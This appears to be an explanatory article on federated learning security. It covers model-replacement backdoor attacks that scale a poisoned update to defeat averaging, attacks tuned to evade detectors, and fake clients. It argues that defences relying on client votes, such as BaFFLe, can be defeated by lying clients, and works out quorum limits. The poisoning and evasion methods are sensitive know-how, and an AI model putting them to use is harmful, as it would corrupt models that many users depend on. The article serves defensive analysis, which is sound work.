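# Why federated learning defences that trust client reports can be defeated by false ones

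## Federated learning and why its defences ask clients for help

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. A central server coordinates them. The name and the basic algorithm come from Google, where *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed training directly on phones. What people type and photograph is excellent training material, but it includes passwords and private messages, so there is good reason not to copy it to a data centre. Google has since trained next-word prediction and emoji suggestion this way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also lists Apple's speech recognition for Siri, hospitals that train on medical records and banks that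 train fraud detectors.

### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks a random subset of clients and sends each one the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains the model on its own data, adjusting the parameters so that the model makes fewer mistakes on that data. It then sends back its update, which is the change it made to the parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model, and starts the next round with a new subset.

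McMahan and colleagues named their version of this procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. It gives more weight to clients with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is client $k$'s model after training in round $t$, $n_k$ is its number of training examples, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. Suppose a parameter starts at 2.0. A client with 300 examples moves it to 2.4, and a client with 100 examples leaves it at 2.0. The new value is ¾ × 2.4 + ¼ × 2.0 = 2.3. Averaging the updates and adding the result to the old model gives the same answer, because every client started from the same model. A client could overstate its $n_k$ to gain weight, so *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, weights all clients equally.

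Daly and colleagues report that training one Japanese language model for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. About 8.5 million different phones contributed. In Google's newest system, phones upload encrypted training data, and servers do the training inside trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove to others which program they ran. The attacks and defences described below apply to the older arrangement, in which clients compute the updates themselves.

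Clients' datasets also differ in kind. One phone may hold mostly messages about football in British English, another mostly work emails from Texas. Researchers call such data non-IID (short for "not independent and identically distributed"). McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of federated learning and showed that FedAvg copes with it. But it makes attacks harder to detect, because honest updates already disagree with one another, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that non-IID data both help poisoning attacks and weaken the averaging rules meant to resist them.

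### What a malicious client can do

A malicious client is one the attacker controls, such as a phone whose learning software carries malware. It can train on any data for any length of time, and can alter the result before sending it. It does not control the server's averaging or the training of honest clients.

Untargeted poisoning, the cruder use of this power, aims to make the model worse in general. A client might send an update of enormous random numbers, making the keyboard suggest nonsense to everybody. Plain averaging has no protection against this. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that a single update can wreck the global model if it is large enough. However, damage this severe is easy to notice.

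A backdoor is harder to notice because it makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer only on certain inputs and behave normally otherwise. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the standard example in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. They trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds while still classifying other pictures correctly. The attack success rate is the share of backdoor inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, so if it labels 90 of 100 photographs of green cars as birds, the rate is 90%. This backdoor works on unaltered photographs, but others need a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to the image.

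Simply training on mislabelled green cars works poorly, because the honest clients' updates dilute the attacker's. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker multiply its update before sending it to offset this dilution, a technique they called model replacement.

Take an equal average of ten clients and a single parameter, currently at 2.0. The attacker has trained a backdoored model in which that parameter is 3.0, so its honest change would be +1.0. Suppose the other nine clients' changes partly cancel and add up to +0.1. If the attacker sends its true change, the average is (1.0 + 0.1) / 10 = 0.11 and the parameter moves to 2.11, which is nowhere near the target. If it sends ten times the change, the average is (10.0 + 0.1) / 10 = 1.01 and the parameter lands at 3.01. The same happens to every parameter at once, so the server has all but installed the attacker's model. In general, with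 current model $G$ and backdoored model $X$, the attacker submits

$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G) + G$$

where the factor $\gamma$ cancels the server's averaging. In the example it is ten, the number of clients in the round. It can be higher where the server takes smaller steps: in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, with 100 clients in all and ten per round, it was 100. The trick works best late in training, when the honest changes are small and tend to cancel.

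One malicious client in one round immediately raised the attack success rate to almost 100%, without reducing accuracy on the ordinary task. The rate then fell gradually as honest updates overwrote the backdoor, though an attacker who controls several clients has more chances to insert it again. On the same image task, model replacement with 1% of the clients was as effective as ordinary data poisoning with 20%.

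Updates scaled up like this are conspicuous, and later tests suggest that the single-round version is the easier one to stop. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Dao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.4% for the scaled attack against plain averaging and 0.0% once the server used norm clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size. Clipping was less effective against gradual poisoning. When a tenth of the clients were malicious and poisoned a little each time the server selected them, clipping reduced the success rate of a fixed pixel trigger only from 58.2% to 48.9%. Against an attack that optimised its trigger, the rate was 100% with or without clipping. A defence therefore needs a way to find a backdoor that arrived in updates of normal size.

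### Why designers turn to clients

The natural remedy is to test the model before accepting it, but this requires test data. As *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) explained early on, a server with a large labelled test set could easily catch a poisoned model by comparing its answers with the correct ones, but in this setting the clients hold the data and the server can't access it. In that paper's scheme, the server therefore sends models to selected clients, which measure accuracy on their own data, and it adjusts the weights in the average according to the results they report.

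*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) applied the idea to repairing a model that already has a backdoor. The repair removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Finding these neurons requires clean inputs, so the server asks the clients to identify them. If the server's own validation set is too small or unrepresentative to show how many neurons it can safely remove, it also asks the clients for test accuracies.

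Dao and colleagues hold that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy guarantees at the core of federated learning, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) lists such data among the things a defence cannot assume in a real deployment. Taken literally, this seems too strict, since a company could pay volunteers for a few thousand sentences without breaching anybody's privacy, and several published defences do rely on a small clean set. The more serious obstacle is making the data representative. McMahan and colleagues noted at the outset that people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles, and that the pictures on their phones are unlike typical Flickr photographs. A keyboard model could pass a test on Wikipedia text and still misbehave in chat, where it will be used.

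The server may also be unable to see individual updates, because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with a separate parameter for each word, which changes only if the user typed that word. Anyone who reads the update can list the words the user typed. The server can compute an average from just the sum of the updates and the sum of the sample counts. The secure aggregation protocol shows it only those sums, so the server might learn that somebody in the group typed "chemotherapy" but not who.

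At the core of the protocol, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. If Anna's value is 4, Ben's is 7 and their mask is 20, Anna sends 24 and Ben sends −13. The server learns nothing useful from either figure alone, but the two add up to 11, the correct total. The real protocol uses modular arithmetic, which makes each masked value look uniformly random. Phones often drop out midway, which would leave their masks uncancelled, so Bonawitz and colleagues added a recovery step that works even if up to a third of users drop out.

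Secure aggregation protects privacy but makes attackers harder to catch. The server sees only the combined model, while norm clipping requires the size of each update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that the server cannot tell that a malicious update went into the sum, let alone who sent it. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes the same tension in more recent work, where stronger privacy tends to remove the signals that filtering needs. A server that lacks good test data is also badly placed to judge the combined model, so the two problems together give designers more reason to ask clients for help than either would alone.

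Secure aggregation now allows limited inspection of updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) cites three systems, ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL, that build checks into the protocol so that each hidden update must stay within a set bound. That should stop a client from multiplying its update by ten, but a bound on size does little against the patient attacker in Dao and colleagues' experiments. Combining such checks with secure aggregation also often requires heavy computation and communication, or weaker assumptions about whom to trust.

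The last reason for asking clients is more of a positive attraction. An attacker who knows the server's test can train against it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the attacker's training objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{model} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{class} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{ano}$$

The first term rewards accuracy on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, the second penalises whatever the server's detector would find abnormal, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. The method assumes that the attacker can compute the second term, but if the detector runs on the private data of many different people, the attacker can only guess at it. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) based their case for *BaFFLe*, a defence in which clients vote on each new model, mainly on this limitation. They argued that planting a backdoor tends to change the model's errors on some other class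 of inputs, and that an attacker can suppress these side effects on data it holds but not on data it has never seen. If so, non-IID data, usually a problem in federated learning, helps the defence. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the backdoor having side effects and on those effects showing up in the data of the clients selected to vote.

For all three reasons, the server seeks help from clients it has reason to distrust. Federated learning on phones is open to almost any device, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw no way to keep attackers out by relying on the devices' own security. Choosing helpers at random does not reliably exclude attackers either. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten helpers at random, the chance that all ten are honest is about 33%, so roughly two selections in three will include at least one attacker. The server also cannot check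 a client's answer against the client's data, because it asked the client in order to avoid needing that data. Andreina and colleagues acknowledged that malicious clients may declare a poisoned model clean or a clean one poisoned, and their defence assumes that fewer than half of the clients chosen in any round are malicious.

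## What a client report is and why trusting it is risky

A report is anything a client sends, other than its update, that the defence uses. Examples are the votes, test accuracies and lists of inactive neurons that some defences collect. A defence is report-dependent if changing the reports while keeping the updates the same could change its decision.

A client can send its report together with its update. To save a round of communication, Andreina and colleagues had the clients that train in a round also judge the latest model. Each client tests the model on its own data, trains the model if it passes, and sends its vote along with its update. A malicious client can tamper with either part without changing the other. If it sends a good update with a false vote, inspecting the updates will not reveal that the vote is false.

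Whether a defence relies on client reports also depends on who computes the numbers it uses. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called Sageflow, which weights each client's contribution by its loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. The server measures that loss on a small dataset of its own, so Sageflow needs no reports. If clients measured their own losses and sent in the results, the same formula would depend on reports. The paper sorts defences by how they process updates, what the server knows and when in training they act, but it has no category for reliance on reports, which makes this difference easy to overlook.

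Most reports are one of three types: verdicts, rankings or statistics, and declared numbers. A verdict is the client's judgement of a model, given as a vote or a test accuracy. Rankings and statistics describe how the model behaves on the client's data, such as which neurons stay inactive on clean inputs. Declared numbers describe the client's own contribution, such as how many examples it trained on or how low its loss was. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (2022) points out that clients can lie about the quantity and quality of their data, and so distort the server's averaging.

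Some defences trust clients without asking them to report anything. Ditto, for example, adds a term to each client's training objective that controls how far the client's own model may drift from the global one. A malicious client can skip this step, though with Ditto it would mostly harm itself, because the step protects the model on its own device. But if a defence needs every client to carry out a step to protect the shared model, and the server cannot check that they did, the server is as exposed as if it had asked for a report and accepted it unchecked.

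### The argument

The case against trusting reports has four premises:

1. The defence's decision depends on client reports.
2. The server cannot check whether those reports are true.
3. The attacker controls some of the clients that report.
4. The attacker knows, or can guess, how the server uses the reports.

If all four hold, the attacker can sway the decision. How far depends on how fully each one holds.

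A defence need not depend on client reports, and many systems don't use them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated learning platforms from industry and academia. Most offer no defence against poisoning, and the only defences named in the paper are Krum and Bulyan, which the server computes from the updates. The argument that false reports can defeat a defence therefore applies mainly to designs in the research literature. A defence can also depend on reports only in part. In one version of BaFFLe, the voting defence by Andreina and colleagues, the server tests the model on its own data and adds its vote to the clients' votes. A server could go further and use reports only as a prompt to run its own test, so that a false alarm would do little more than waste some computing time.

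To check a report fully, the server would have to confirm both that the client ran the right computation and that it used suitable data. Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware can help verify the computation, but the suitability of the data is harder to check. *OPFL* (2026), a system for checking clients' training, tests whether a client's result matches the data to which the client committed itself, but explicitly does not try to determine whether those data are benign. Similarly, a client voting on whether a model is poisoned could run the prescribed test correctly on photographs chosen to make a poisoned model look clean. *SLVR* (2025), which uses secure computation to test updates on clients' data, therefore assumes that malicious clients may have crafted the test data too. Cruder checks can still limit the attacker to plausible false claims, for example by rejecting a report that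 a phone holds ten billion training examples.

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the rule. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) cites "Shannon's Maxim", the principle that a designer should assume the enemy knows the system. Its attacker knows the aggregation method and the defence, but not the defence's parameters. In *SLVR*, the attacker knows everything except the honest clients' data, updates and random choices. Keeping the rule secret would do little to protect a vote, because a vote of "clean" helps a poisoned model however many votes are needed to reject it. Secrecy should matter more for a ranking of neurons, because a useful lie depends on which neurons carry the backdoor and how the server combines the rankings.

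Whether false reports can defeat a defence depends on both the share of reporting clients the attacker controls and how much each report can affect the result. In a vote, each false report changes the count by one, so the attacker needs enough clients to reach the quorum or prevent others from reaching it. If the server averages the numbers clients report without limiting them, a single client may be enough.

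### Two reasons to lie

An attacker may lie to hide a poisoned model or to raise a false alarm about a clean one. In BaFFLe, a successful false alarm makes the server discard a good model and return to the previous one. When clients report rankings of neurons, an attacker can likewise protect the neurons that carry a backdoor or get the server to remove useful ones.

Hiding is the harder of the two because the attacker must get a poisoned update into the average and also have enough liars among the clients that judge the result. BaFFLe's server picks those clients at random after computing the model, so the attacker must submit its update before it knows how many votes it will control. However, with secure aggregation, the server can discard the model but cannot tell who poisoned it, so an attacker that fails can try again.

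False alarms require no poisoned update, so even perfect inspection of updates would not stop them. But they are easier to notice than reports that hide a poisoned model, because training stalls when the server keeps rejecting models. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a company might poison a competitor's model to make it slightly less accurate. A company could similarly use false alarms to slow a competitor's training. False alarms could also let more poisoned models through later, because an operator who sees repeated rejections but never finds an attack may well relax the rejection rule.

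This makes the rule hard to set. Requiring fewer votes to reject a model makes false alarms easier, while requiring more makes hiding easier.

### Two thought experiments

Suppose ten clients vote on whether a model has a backdoor, each with a perfect backdoor detector. Three are malicious and vote the opposite of what their detectors show. The majority is still right every time, by seven votes to three. But if six clients are malicious, the vote always gives the wrong answer, even though the detectors are still perfect.

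A better detector improves only the votes of clients that report its result. A detection rate measured with honest voters therefore cannot show how well the vote would work with dishonest ones. Votes can still be useful when some voters lie. With perfect detectors, an honest majority would be enough to protect the server.

Now suppose all ten clients have an ordinary test, which compares the model's answers with the correct labels on their own photographs. The model contains the backdoor from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment and labels green cars as birds. One honest client has only photographs of dogs, so it runs the test correctly, finds nothing wrong and votes "clean". A lying client would cast the same vote, so the server cannot tell them apart.

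Honest clients' mistakes can also combine with malicious clients' lies. Say three of the ten clients are malicious and seven are honest, but only four of the honest ones have photographs on which the poisoned model misbehaves. Those four vote "poisoned", while the other three honest clients vote "clean" along with the three malicious ones. A simple majority therefore accepts the backdoor, even though 70% of the voters are honest. An honest client with very few photographs of birds may also reject a good model because its error rate on birds jumps by chance.

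Andreina and colleagues found this problem in their own experiments. None of their validating clients held backdoor examples, so they had to detect the backdoor by its side effects on other images. When the attacker tuned its update to avoid those side effects on its own data, most of the poisoned models still received at least five "poisoned" votes out of ten. The researchers inferred that up to half of the clients might misjudge a model, and concluded that a simple majority vote gives malicious clients a considerable advantage whenever data are non-IID.

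It is difficult for a server to identify liars on phones from their record over many rounds, because each phone takes part so rarely. For this reason, Khan and colleagues rule out FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, for large phone networks. A liar could also vote honestly until the one round that matters, and would then have a better record than the client with the dog photographs.

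### How many clients an attacker can control

Papers on defences commonly assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. *SCRUB-FL* calls this a standard assumption, and *FL-CLEANER* makes it too. It is a condition under which a defence is supposed to work, not an estimate of what attackers can achieve. It also doesn't guarantee an honest majority in any particular vote. If 40% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten voters at random, at least six will be malicious about 17% of the time.

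The share of clients an attacker could control depends on how it obtains them. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found in *Fake or Compromised?* that some papers assume the attacker compromises real clients, for instance with malware, and controls less than 1% of the total, while others assume it creates fake clients and controls more than 10%. A single computer can run many fake phones using free Android emulators. Large applications such as Gboard and Siri have protections against this, but an application built on third-party code may not. *CARVY-FL* (2026) still distinguishes between fake and compromised clients.

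Mozaffari and colleagues estimated what fake and compromised clients cost an attacker. They assumed that an attacker can rent control of a hacked device, such as a traffic camera, for $1, and that 1% of these devices run the target application and hold real data for it. A fake client then costs $1, while a compromised client costs $100 because the attacker must rent a hundred devices to find a suitable one. They also proposed a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients.

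The table shows the cost of controlling 10% of the clients in a system that began with 1,000, and how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on CIFAR-10. The server combined the updates using either the median of each parameter or Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another.

| Clients the attacker used | Assumed cost | Accuracy lost with median | Accuracy lost with Multi-Krum |
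|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 49.3 |

One compromised client and $111 worth of fake clients did nearly as much damage to the median as $10,000 worth of compromised clients. These prices are assumptions, and the researchers chose the 10% share of fake clients for the test, along with shares of 5%, 20% and 30%. The cost also grows with the system. An attacker would need about 111,000 fakes, or $111,000 at the same rate, to make up 10% of a system with a million honest clients.

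These experiments used poisoned updates, and false reports may be even cheaper. Fake clients did little harm under Multi-Krum because they had no real data from which to build a convincing update, but a false vote requires no data. If the server counts every vote equally, a $1 fake client has as much influence as a $100 compromised phone, and the attacker doesn't need the hybrid attack's image generator. A convincing ranking or loss might take more effort if the server compares it with what other clients send.

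Shejwalkar and colleagues had reached a much more reassuring conclusion two years earlier, and Houmansadr is an author of both papers. Drawing on surveys and discussions with experts, they argued that an attacker able to alter updates directly could realistically control at most about 0.01% of the clients in a large phone network, while one able only to tamper with the training data on devices might reach 0.1%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so the 25% that some attack papers assume would mean 250 million phones. Buying phones would cost about $25 each. The attacker would also have to evade antivirus software and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

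When 0.01% of clients were malicious, the strongest attacks on plain averaging reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6% to 82.9%. With norm clipping or another robust rule, the loss was under one percentage point. Most of this protection comes from sampling, because the server picks so few clients that many rounds include no malicious ones. Khan and colleagues tested an attack using data from about 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It had no effect on plain averaging when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. They considered it impractical for an attacker to control the 60,000 devices needed to reach the 20% common in defence papers.

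Sampling clients at random also protects votes. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, a random group of ten will include one about once in a thousand rounds, and a single false vote should rarely matter. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker who wants a 99% chance of controlling at least four of the ten clients in a round must compromise 71 clients out of 100. But an attacker who can wait doesn't need such a high chance in every round, and so needs far fewer clients. With 20 out of 100, it would control four or more of the ten in about 11% of rounds.

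The two papers conflict less than their conclusions seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that the operator keeps out fake accounts, and argued that a provider facing millions of them should fix this before using federated learning. Mozaffari and colleagues examined what happens when the operator has not fixed it. Both studied only untargeted attacks, which need continuing influence to keep accuracy low. A backdoor attack may need only one successful round, so being selected rarely is less of an obstacle.

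Low percentages are also less reassuring in small systems. One dishonest hospital among twenty is 5% of the voters, and it votes in every round if the server consults every member. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered direct manipulation of updates unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. That reasoning seems sound for attacks by outside hackers, but less so for attacks by a member with its own reasons to lie.

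On this evidence, controlling who can join is at least as important as the design of the vote. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a registry that rejects participants without a credential from a trusted issuer, so that one attacker cannot pose as a hundred hospitals. This works only if the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe. It also does not stop compromised clients, since malware on a registered hospital's computer would report under a valid identity.

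## Client votes on whether a model is poisoned

A vote is the simplest report a client can send, because it can only be "clean" or "poisoned". BaFFLe, the voting defence introduced above, is a useful example because its designers published both a rule for counting votes and an estimate of how many lying clients the rule can withstand.

### How BaFFLe reaches a verdict

After each round, the server randomly picks a group of clients to test the new model on their own data. Andreina and colleagues used ten in their experiments. The server sends each of these validating clients the new model and the most recently accepted models (21 in the researchers' preferred setting) as examples of normal progress.

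Each client then compares the models' mistakes class by class, using two error rates. For the class "bird", it measures what share of its bird photographs the model labels as something else, and what share of the photographs labelled "bird" show something else. It records how much each rate changed from one model to the next, which gives 20 changes if there are ten classes.

Suppose a client has 40 photographs of birds. The previous model mislabelled 4 of them and the new one mislabels 5, so the error rate rises from 10% to 12.5%, which is probably in line with earlier changes. If the new model mislabels 12 instead, the rate rises to 30%, which would stand out if earlier changes were only a few percentage points.

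To decide whether a change stands out, the client treats the 20 numbers as a single point and calculates its local outlier factor, a standard measure of how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means the point is about as isolated as its neighbours. The client votes "poisoned" if the value for the new model is higher than the average for the last five accepted updates. This threshold depends on the client's own data, so it differs between clients and the attacker cannot calculate it.

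Finally, the server counts the votes. If the "poisoned" votes reach a fixed quorum, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one. A client that doesn't reply has the same effect as one that votes "clean", so an attacker could also help a poisoned model get accepted by keeping honest clients offline.

### What the experiments tested

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients. Ten clients trained in each round. The attacker used model replacement, the scaled-up attack described earlier. On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds, and on FEMNIST it made the model mistake one whole class for another. The main tests began with a well-trained model and ran for 50 more rounds, three of which included a poisoned update. The researchers repeated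 each test five times.

With a quorum of five, the clients' votes caught every poisoned model on both datasets. They wrongly rejected at most 2.9% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on FEMNIST.

These results depend on how many earlier models the clients compare. BaFFLe missed every poisoned model on FEMNIST when this history was half as long, and the clients' votes missed 60% of poisoned models in one of the CIFAR-10 tests when it was 50% longer. The researchers chose the middle setting after testing all three against these same attacks, so a new attack or dataset might need a different setting, which the operator has no way to find in advance.

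FEMNIST is also an easy test of voting, because the attack changed a whole class and all the validating clients noticed it. Every quorum from three to nine gave perfect results. CIFAR-10 is more informative because the quorum affected the results. With a quorum of seven or lower, BaFFLe missed very few poisoned models, which implies that nearly all of them received at least seven "poisoned" votes out of ten. The researchers recommended a quorum between five and seven.

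The experiment also included an adaptive attacker, which knows the defence and tunes its update to keep the model's errors normal on the attacker's own data. The clients' votes missed 11.1% of these updates in one test and none in the other two. All the miss rates reported for this experiment are multiples of one-ninth, which suggests about nine poisoned updates per test. With so few, a defence that missed a fifth of such updates would still catch all nine about 13% of the time.

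In the experiments that Andreina and colleagues describe, the attacker sends poisoned updates, but every validating client runs the test as instructed and votes honestly. BaFFLe's published tolerance for lying clients is therefore calculated from honest votes, and no experiment has confirmed it.

### How many liars a quorum can withstand

Suppose $m$ of the $n$ validating clients are malicious. Let $a$ be the share of honest clients that miss a poisoned model and $b$ the share that flag a clean one. Both are honest errors, meaning wrong reports from clients that followed the rules.

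To raise a false alarm, all $m$ liars vote "poisoned" on a clean model, and $b(n-m)$ honest clients do the same by mistake. The quorum $q$ must be higher than this total. To hide a poisoned model, the liars all vote "clean", which leaves only the $(1-a)(n-m)$ honest clients that noticed the problem. The quorum must be no higher than this number. Together, these conditions give

$$m + b(n-m) < q \le (1-a)(n-m)$$

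A suitable quorum can exist only if the left-hand side is smaller than the right-hand side, which rearranges to

$$\frac{m}{n} < \frac{1-a-b}{2-a-b}$$

If honest clients never make mistakes, the limit is half, so a group of ten can withstand up to four liars. One version of the BaFFLe paper uses this condition. If half of the honest clients miss a poisoned model but none flags a clean one, the limit falls to a third, or 3.33 out of ten. This is the figure that Andreina and colleagues give for BaFFLe, using the error rate they inferred from the adaptive attacks. (They use the symbol ρ in two inconsistent senses, so the derivation here uses separate letters.)

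Because votes are whole numbers, the real limit for a group of ten clients is two liars, not 3.33. With three liars, the quorum must be at least four to prevent false alarms. Half of the seven honest clients is 3.5, so if only three of them notice the backdoor, the server accepts it. With two liars, four of the eight honest clients notice the backdoor, so a quorum of three or four works.

A quorum of five, the setting used for the main results, cannot tolerate any liars at this error rate. If all ten clients are honest, five notice the backdoor on average, which is just enough. If one of the ten lies, the average falls to 4.5. Quorums of six and seven, also in the recommended range, would fail even if every client were honest.

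The table repeats the calculation for other error rates, again with ten validating clients.

| Honest clients that miss a poisoned model | Honest clients that flag a clean model | Liars must number fewer than | Most liars withstood, with the quorum needed | Liars withstood with a quorum of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.00 | 4 (quorum 5 or 6) | 4 |
| 30% | 0% | 4.12 | 3 (quorum 4) | 2 |
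| 50% | 0% | 3.33 | 2 (quorum 3 or 4) | 0 |
| 50% | 15% | 2.59 | 2 (quorum 4) | 0 |

The 30% row roughly matches the ordinary attack on CIFAR-10, where poisoned models nearly always received seven votes or more. The 50% rows represent a well-tuned adaptive attack. The 15% figure is an estimate based on BaFFLe's server-only version, in which a single tester wrongly flagged between 11% and 19% of clean CIFAR-10 models. If individual clients do about as badly, the assumption that honest clients never flag a clean model is too generous.

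Even a limit of two liars holds only on average. Suppose each honest client in a group of ten independently has a 50% chance of missing a poisoned model and a 15% chance of flagging a clean one. With a quorum of four, two liars could then hide about 36% of poisoned models and get the server to reject about 34% of clean ones. The group therefore has little margin when its honest members are often wrong. These percentages are only a rough guide, because clients with similar data make similar mistakes and so real errors are unlikely to be independent.

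The recommended quorums also protect better against false alarms than against missed attacks. If rejecting a model takes seven of ten votes and honest clients make no errors, an attacker would need seven votes to block a clean model but only four to protect a poisoned one. A high quorum made sense in experiments where no client lied, because it stopped honest clients' false flags from blocking clean models, and enough clients still noticed the attack.

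### Choosing voters at random

BaFFLe picks its validating clients at random, so the number of liars among them varies from round to round. The table shows how often a group of ten would include at least one liar, and how often it would include at least three, assuming a large population.

| Malicious share of all clients | Rounds with at least one liar | Rounds with at least three liars |
|---|---|---|
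| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% |
| 20% | 89% | 32% |

If half of the honest clients miss the backdoor, no quorum can withstand three liars. With a quorum of five, a single liar may be enough to defeat the vote. An operator who expects only 1% of clients to be malicious would therefore be fairly safe with a quorum of three or four, but a quorum of five would expose the operator to both a well-tuned attack and a liar in up to a tenth of rounds.

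The attacker also needs a malicious client among those that trained the model. If 10% of clients are malicious, at least one of the ten training clients is malicious in 65% of rounds. If we assume for simplicity that three lying voters are always enough and two never are, an attacker that poisons the model whenever it can would succeed about once every 22 rounds. If 20% of clients are malicious, it would succeed about once every three or four rounds. The Japanese keyboard model mentioned earlier took 3,000 rounds to train.

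The attacker may need to get a poisoned model accepted only once, since model replacement can install a backdoor in a single round. BaFFLe then makes the backdoor harder to find, because the server adds the accepted model to the history it sends to later validating clients. Those clients look for sudden changes from recent models, and a backdoor already present in the model they compare against causes no such change. Later honest updates may gradually remove the backdoor, but they have little time to do so if the attacker strikes near the end of training.

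Andreina and colleagues inserted backdoors early in training, at rounds 100 and 300, before switching BaFFLe on. They found that these backdoors disappeared almost immediately because the model was still changing quickly. BaFFLe caught all but one of the later attempts.

A false alarm, by contrast, usually wastes one round of training. This is serious only if the attacker can repeat it often. The difference is a reason to prefer a lower quorum than the experiments suggest, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer hidden backdoors.

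Failed attacks show up as rejected models. In the example with 10% malicious clients, the server would reject about 13 poisoned models for every one it accepted, and an operator should notice that something was wrong. With 20%, it would reject only about two, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary false alarms.

Larger groups are a more direct remedy because their share of liars varies less. Suppose the server consults 50 clients and half of the honest ones miss the backdoor. A quorum of 17 withstands up to 16 liars. If 20% of all clients are malicious, the group exceeds that limit in about 1.4% of rounds, whereas a group of ten exceeds its own limit in 32%. The disadvantage is that more clients must download data. Andreina and colleagues estimated that each validating client must download about 200 MB of earlier models, or 20 MB with compression. Without compression, 50 clients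 would download about 10 GB per round. A larger group also does not help if the share of malicious clients in the whole population is above the share the quorum can withstand.

### Voting on each client's model

BaFFLe's clients judge the combined model, so if they vote to reject it, the honest clients' updates from that round are lost too. Other defences ask clients to judge each submitted model separately. The server can then remove the poisoned models and average the rest, but lying voters can also target a particular client by voting against its model.

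*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) examines this problem for hospitals that train a model together without a central server. A dishonest hospital could vote against a rival's good updates to damage its reputation and eventually have it excluded, a tactic known as bad-mouthing. In two earlier systems, VBFL and LBFL, validators base their votes on accuracy measured with private data. The votes are public, but nobody else can check the measurements behind them. Both systems rely on reputation scores to restrain liars, but *PoCQ* points out that a large enough group of malicious participants can keep its own scores high.

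Validators can also do a lot of damage through honest mistakes. Abed and colleagues simulated 20 participants classifying images of colon tissue, with no attackers. When the participants' data differed in kind, VBFL excluded 10.4% of honest updates and LBFL excluded 80.8%. When the data were similar, the figures were 40.0% and 50.4%. These figures include updates from participants that the systems had already suspended, so they overstate how often validators voted wrongly. The researchers were also promoting a competing system, although for the differing data they used the most lenient settings under which each system kept training. Still, when a system excludes this many honest updates without an attack, a bad-mouthing attacker's false votes would be hard to tell from honest mistakes.

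*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce both problems by giving voters a more sensitive test and counting their votes in a way that tolerates honest mistakes. It is designed mainly for small groups of institutions, such as hospitals. Every client in a round receives the other clients' models and votes on whether each is poisoned. Because these models could reveal private data, the clients test them inside protected hardware.

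The test examines the model's hidden layers. A neural network processes a photograph in successive layers. The last one produces the label, and those before it are called hidden layers. A backdoor may leave the labels of ordinary photographs unchanged, but Rieger and colleagues argue that it must alter the behaviour of some hidden layers to work.

Each validating client runs its photographs through the current global model and all the submitted models, and records the output of every layer. It measures how far each submitted model's outputs have moved from the global model's, then divides this distance by the distance for its own newly trained model, which it treats as honest. A ratio of 3 means that the submitted model's outputs moved three times as far as those of the client's own model.

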